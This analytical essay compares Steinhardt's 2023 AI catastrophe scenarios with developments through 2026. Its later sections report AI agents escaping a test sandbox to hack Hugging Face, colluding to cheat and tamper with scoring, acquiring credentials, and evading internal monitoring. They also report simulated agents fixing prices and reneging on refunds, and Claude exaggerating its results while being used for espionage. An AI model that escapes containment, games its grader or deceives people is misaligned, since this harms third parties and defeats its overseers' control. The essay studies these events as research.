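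Readers of Steinhardt's June forecast had already argued about whether better AI would help hackers at all. One thought it would favour defenders. He argued that 100 hours of attack might break a system that took 10 hours to secure, but 100,000 hours would be much less likely to break one that took 1,000. With enough work, defenders can prove mathematically that software behaves as intended. Others replied that many people run outdated software and that some manufacturers have no process for fixing their products. Another reader suggested that AI might help attackers at first and defenders later. A temporary advantage could be enough for the physics scenario, which lasts only weeks, but the cyberattack scenario needs attackers to stay ahead permanently.

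### Stories and base rates

On 5 December 2023, less than a month after publishing the vignettes, Steinhardt criticised the method he had used in them. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he wrote that stories are good at conveying concrete risks but "a bad way to predict the future". Most stories are too specific to be probable, and they tend to have short, simple chains of causes, while real events have many causes. Most competitive forecasters instead begin with a reference class, a set of comparable past events, and work out how often such events occur.

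Steinhardt used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. Since 1500, 11 events on them had each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which puts the chance of such an event at about 2% a year. He estimated the chance of an event that kills 10% at 0.2% a year, because an event ten times as deadly is roughly a tenth as common. This gives a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

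The 0.2% figure is rough, since it amounts to only about one such event since 1500. The number of recorded catastrophes also jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, which Steinhardt attributes to better reporting. More recent decades have been calmer. Nine famines and five major wars each killed at least 0.1% of humanity in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each did in the second half.

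He then compared AI with the causes of these catastrophes. Some were self-replicating organisms that their victims had not adapted to, and others were groups of people who coordinated to gain land, resources or power. AI can copy itself too, and developers might train it to coordinate in much larger groups than humans can. But no new technology had yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, and AI might help prevent famines. Steinhardt expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% and promised to justify this in his next post. None of the posts listed under jsteinhardt up to March 2025 has a title that fits.

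The extra 10% from December cannot be used to check the 3–20% he gave the scenarios in November, because the two estimates measure different things. The December figure is the chance that an event kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, while the November figures concern whether extinction or permanent damage is possible. For example, a virus that killed 20% of people would count toward the December figure even if society recovered, while a permanent loss of digital devices that killed few people would fall under the November figures.

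One part of *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* casts doubt on the cyberattack scenario. In it, Steinhardt studied how animal species die out and found that new predators and diseases rarely wipe out a species, because they run short of prey or hosts first. The exceptions have something else to live on. Human hunters, for example, could drive large mammals to extinction because they had plenty of other food. The computer virus depends entirely on the devices it disables, so to last it would have to keep some of them working or leave dormant copies that could reactivate later.

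Base rates can also mislead when the world is changing quickly. Steinhardt considered whether catastrophes might occur at a steady rate per doubling of the world economy rather than per year. If so, there should be many more per decade now, because the economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the previous 1,900 years. He saw no sign of this in his data but had not analysed it in detail.

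### Turning stories into probabilities

Counting past events cannot reveal a kind of disaster that has never happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse than the worst known event can occur. They propose combining stories with estimates to assign probabilities to events that nobody had imagined. One group writes a detailed account of a possible AI catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The first group then publishes the story with an updated estimate of the risk and writes another story.

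The idea comes from a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and the programme specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

In the simplest model, catastrophes occur at random at an average rate λ, and each causes a loss of random size *Z*. The expected loss over a period *t* is λ*t* times the average of *Z*. By this measure, a 2% yearly chance of losing 1% of humanity is as bad as a 0.2% yearly chance of losing 10%, since the expected loss in both cases is 0.02% of humanity a year. Steinhardt's rarer catastrophes therefore deserve as much attention as the more common ones.

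His talks with the biologists were a small version of this process, because he showed them a story and they pointed him to more feasible ones. But he set the probabilities himself, and his stories lack details that an underwriter would need, such as how many people would die if all digital devices stopped working. Carpenter and colleagues show in a mathematical model that the process can improve on relying only on past events, but underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, so it is uncertain how much better than Steinhardt they would do.

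A blog essay of July 2026, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, avoids some of the problems of single stories by sorting bad outcomes into overlapping families. These are misuse, loss of control over AI, concentration of power among a few people, a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine. The author guesses that a hot mess is the most likely bad outcome. This is partly a matter of definition, because the category also includes whatever doesn't fit the others. But the guess also fits Steinhardt's finding that catastrophes tend to have several causes. In the leading account of the Black Death, for example, a changing climate drove rodents into populated areas, and famine had already weakened Europeans.

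The essay's author is less worried about cyberattacks than Steinhardt, who ranked a cyberattack scenario in his top two. The author expects AI to help defenders more in the end, because it should make bugs cheaper to fix and could give even small organisations round-the-clock security, though attackers may adopt it sooner. The author is less sure about biological weapons, which Steinhardt ranked last.

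None of the four scenarios is about a small group of people using AI to take power, although Steinhardt had raised this danger in October. Generals and soldiers may refuse to carry out a commander's orders, and autonomous weapons would remove that limit. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* raises a similar worry about civil servants, because AI systems in their place would not resign or leak information when told to go after a government's opponents. This danger makes it harder to choose remedies, because limiting the best models to a few trusted users would help keep them from hackers and terrorists but would also give those users more power over everyone else.

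## How the assumptions compare with AI in December 2026

### The dated forecasts

AI met all three mathematics forecasts in Steinhardt's June 2023 post early. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected a score of 92% on the MATH benchmark by 2025. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reported a score of 94.8% for the o1 model in September 2024. The forecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2028, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached the gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 in July 2025.

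The third forecast, Steinhardt's own, was that GPT2030 would be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. It is harder to date because his test compares the system with one university's faculty on randomly chosen theorems, so it measures typical performance rather than occasional successes. Two results from autumn 2026 suggest that the forecast came true about four years early. QbitAI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. In October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991.

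Proofs are easy to check, though, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about persuasion or running a business.

### The seven abilities

The scenarios require a single system with seven abilities, and Steinhardt's median estimate for such a system was 2035. By December 2026, AI had reached two of the abilities and partly reached the other five.

| Ability | Status | A result from 2025–2026 |
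|---|---|---|
| Superhuman programming and hacking | Reached | GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK government's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs |
| Superhuman persuasion | Partly reached | Claude 3.5 Sonnet swayed people's quiz answers more often than paid human persuaders did |
| Superhuman conceptual protein design | Partly reached | Chai-2 produced working antibodies for half of 52 targets, from at most 20 designs each |
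| Copying itself | Partly reached | Leading models passed over 60% of simplified self-replication tests |
| Sharing what copies learn | Partly reached | The code editor Cursor updated a model several times a day from its users' reactions |
| Thinking five times as fast as a human | Reached | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark wrote over 1,000 tokens a second |
| Human-level planning and decision-making | Partly reached | The best agent's score on real freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months |

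The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the hacking result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI says the simulated network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no defenders were fighting back. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

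Whether this is superhuman depends on the standard. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. But Steinhardt expected AI to beat human hackers mainly through scale and persistence, and by that standard it has. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level, which covers models that can attack many well-protected real systems using previously unknown flaws without human help.

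The evidence on persuasion comes from short encounters. Schoenegger and colleagues tested Claude against paid human persuaders in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Hackenburg and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments, with nearly 77,000 people, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Scenario 2 depends on persuasion that lasts for years, which gives people time to check the claims.

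Chai Discovery's Chai-2 is a specialised design model, whereas Steinhardt imagined a system that could also connect such designs to the scientific literature and plan the next experiment. Cursor's model learns from more than 400 million requests a day, much as Steinhardt described, but it is also specialised and only predicts a programmer's next edit.

A model can easily copy itself once it has access to its own weights and a spare machine, but getting the weights and the machine is harder. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers simplified versions of these steps, so a 60% pass rate in 2025 does not mean that a model could escape from a guarded data centre 60% of the time.

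Speed was the easiest ability to reach. In his June post, Steinhardt took human speed to be 500 tokens a minute, so five times human speed is about 42 tokens a second. One reader of the post noted that a version of GPT-4 released in November 2023, the month of the vignettes, had briefly run at 50 tokens a second soon after release. Codex-Spark, a smaller OpenAI model released in February 2026, is about 120 times as fast as a human by Steinhardt's measure.

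The planning result comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reported the 41.3% score for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. At that rate of progress, agents could soon match professionals on most of the projects. But half of the projects took a human less than about 12 hours, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could carry out a secret business plan over several years.

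### What a copy costs to run

In November 2023, Steinhardt assumed that GPT2030++ would need at most 10¹⁴ operations per token. Developers have since turned to models that use only a small part of their network for each token. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, so the model needs about 6.4 × 10¹⁰. This is less than a fifth of what GPT-3 needed and about 1/1,600 of Steinhardt's upper limit.

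At his assumed speed of four tokens a second, 10¹⁸ operations per second could therefore run 3.9 million copies instead of 2,500. At the June speed of 500 tokens a minute, it could run 1.9 million.

Chips achieve less in practice because they spend much of their time moving data. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that a server with eight Nvidia chips produced about 14,800 tokens a second from a model with 37 billion active parameters, enough for 3,700 copies at four tokens a second. Steinhardt's estimate required about 1,000 chips for 2,500 copies, so the increase in copies per chip is closer to 185-fold than 1,600-fold.

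A system as capable as GPT2030++ may be larger than Kimi K2.5. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning, and Steinhardt had already noted that a model's word accomplishes less than a word of human thought. Still, a model with 50 times as many active parameters as Kimi K2.5 would need only 3% of the 10¹⁴ operations he allowed. His assumption now looks far too cautious, and a hacker might need a few dozen servers or fewer to run thousands of copies.

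Memory limits how much the botnet route gains from models that need less compute. Even with Steinhardt's 1,000-fold loss, his imagined botnet of 10 million machines would have enough compute for about 350,000 copies of a model that needs as little as Kimi K2.5, up from 225. But a trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, far more than a phone or an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Each copy would still have to be split across many machines, or the model distilled into a smaller one.

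### A narrow goal pursued into another company

The closest real event to the physics scenario took place in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, and had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July and described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

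The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident were among these 198. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. Most soon had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days afterwards, without improving their scores.

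*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found when they examined about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They also tried to disguise their cheating, but rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

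Much of this fits Steinhardt's account of drives. The agents' goal was narrow and harmless in itself, but they pursued it far outside the setting where it made sense. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Acquiring such resources is a convergent instrumental subgoal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes the incident as unauthorised resource acquisition and as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues a learned goal in situations where its developers did not want it to.

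The drive in the scenario grew out of a single long run, whereas OpenAI traced the July behaviour partly to training, which had reinforced the agents' growing habit of probing their surroundings for ways to cheat. That is closer to the reward hacking in Steinhardt's October post. The July case also gives a better answer to the reader who asked how a model would get from collecting facts to hacking. The July agents were skilled hackers stuck on a hacking task, so breaking into another system was a small step for them.

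The text the agents read also affected what they did. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but it proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Menon and colleagues had found a milder form of this effect in their goal-drift experiments. Other July agents read the same messages and refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

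The biggest difference is that, unlike Steinhardt's model, the agents did not turn on the people who might stop them. Some of the July agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scoring. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever the agent used a destructive command on the company's cloud systems, it only simulated the result. Most of its 17,600 actions failed.

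This restraint is only partly reassuring. The agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services and caused an outage without planning to. They could also pursue their goal without conflict, whereas Steinhardt's model expects a shutdown.

The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, although Steinhardt had thought a model would struggle to hack its own developer unnoticed. A team at OpenAI had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant those signs were. OpenAI began a broad investigation only after an alert on 19 July. It says that the monitoring it now uses would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that ChatGPT's set-up can make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. This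 suggests that the danger was greatest inside the laboratory, where tests ran with fewer protections.

The incident could serve as the early warning that the physics scenario leaves out. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and so does one of the outside investigators in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, who adds that it might be the last. But in September, AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

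### Businesses run by competing agents

For the competition scenario, the best evidence comes from simulations. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The training rewarded only success with the audience, which is close to Steinhardt's "cutthroat" dial. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 189%. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

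Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run rival vending machines in a simulated market. It told them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance over a year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made the most money. It organised price-fixing with its competitors and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. A strongly worded instruction was enough to produce this behaviour without gradual training pressure.

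Both experiments support the early part of the scenario, but they also support the objection that lesser misconduct would come first. Neither tested whether an agent could hide a plan from capable rivals. The scenario also assumes cheap household robots, which is a separate uncertainty. In June 2023, Steinhardt gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model would be able to assemble a scale-model Ferrari by 2030.

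### State hackers and self-spreading AI

Governments already use language models in cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check its results.

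This covers the first step of the third scenario but not the next, in which the model runs on the computers it has hijacked. The Chinese group used Claude through Anthropic, so Anthropic could ban its accounts. In November 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that Russian military hackers had used malware in Ukraine that got its commands from a language model on a remote server. That malware would stop receiving commands if the server stopped responding, a weakness Steinhardt's virus doesn't have.

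The July intrusion came closer to an attack that outgrows its target, because the agents went from a test program to another company's servers without human direction. But the scenario requires copies of the model that can run, adapt and multiply outside the developer's control. The agents spread access and information. OpenAI had started them itself, and its account does not describe any of them copying the model's weights to a hijacked machine. Cheaper models and better hacking make such copies more feasible than they were in 2023, especially for models whose weights anyone can download.

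### AI in the biology laboratory

In the fourth scenario, the AI system mainly helps trained biologists solve problems quickly. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) measures a similar ability, using difficult questions about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

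Good answers from a language model do not necessarily make people better at practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on biology tasks. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core tasks, so the models made no clear difference. However, the first group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit because so few people completed the core tasks.

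This supports Steinhardt's view that practical knowledge is a serious obstacle, although his terrorists recruit people with doctorates, who might get more out of a model's advice than novices do. The models in the trial are also more than a year old. AISI found a larger effect on planning. Novices with a model's help were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a virology experiment as those without it. Together, the two results suggest that AI has so far helped more with planning than with practical work.

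Developers have responded to the uncertainty with precautions. Anthropic tightened its protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Two months later, OpenAI began to treat its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. These precautions cover models that the companies control. They offer little protection once a model is stolen, as in Steinhardt's scenario, because the terrorists can run their copy without the developer's safeguards.
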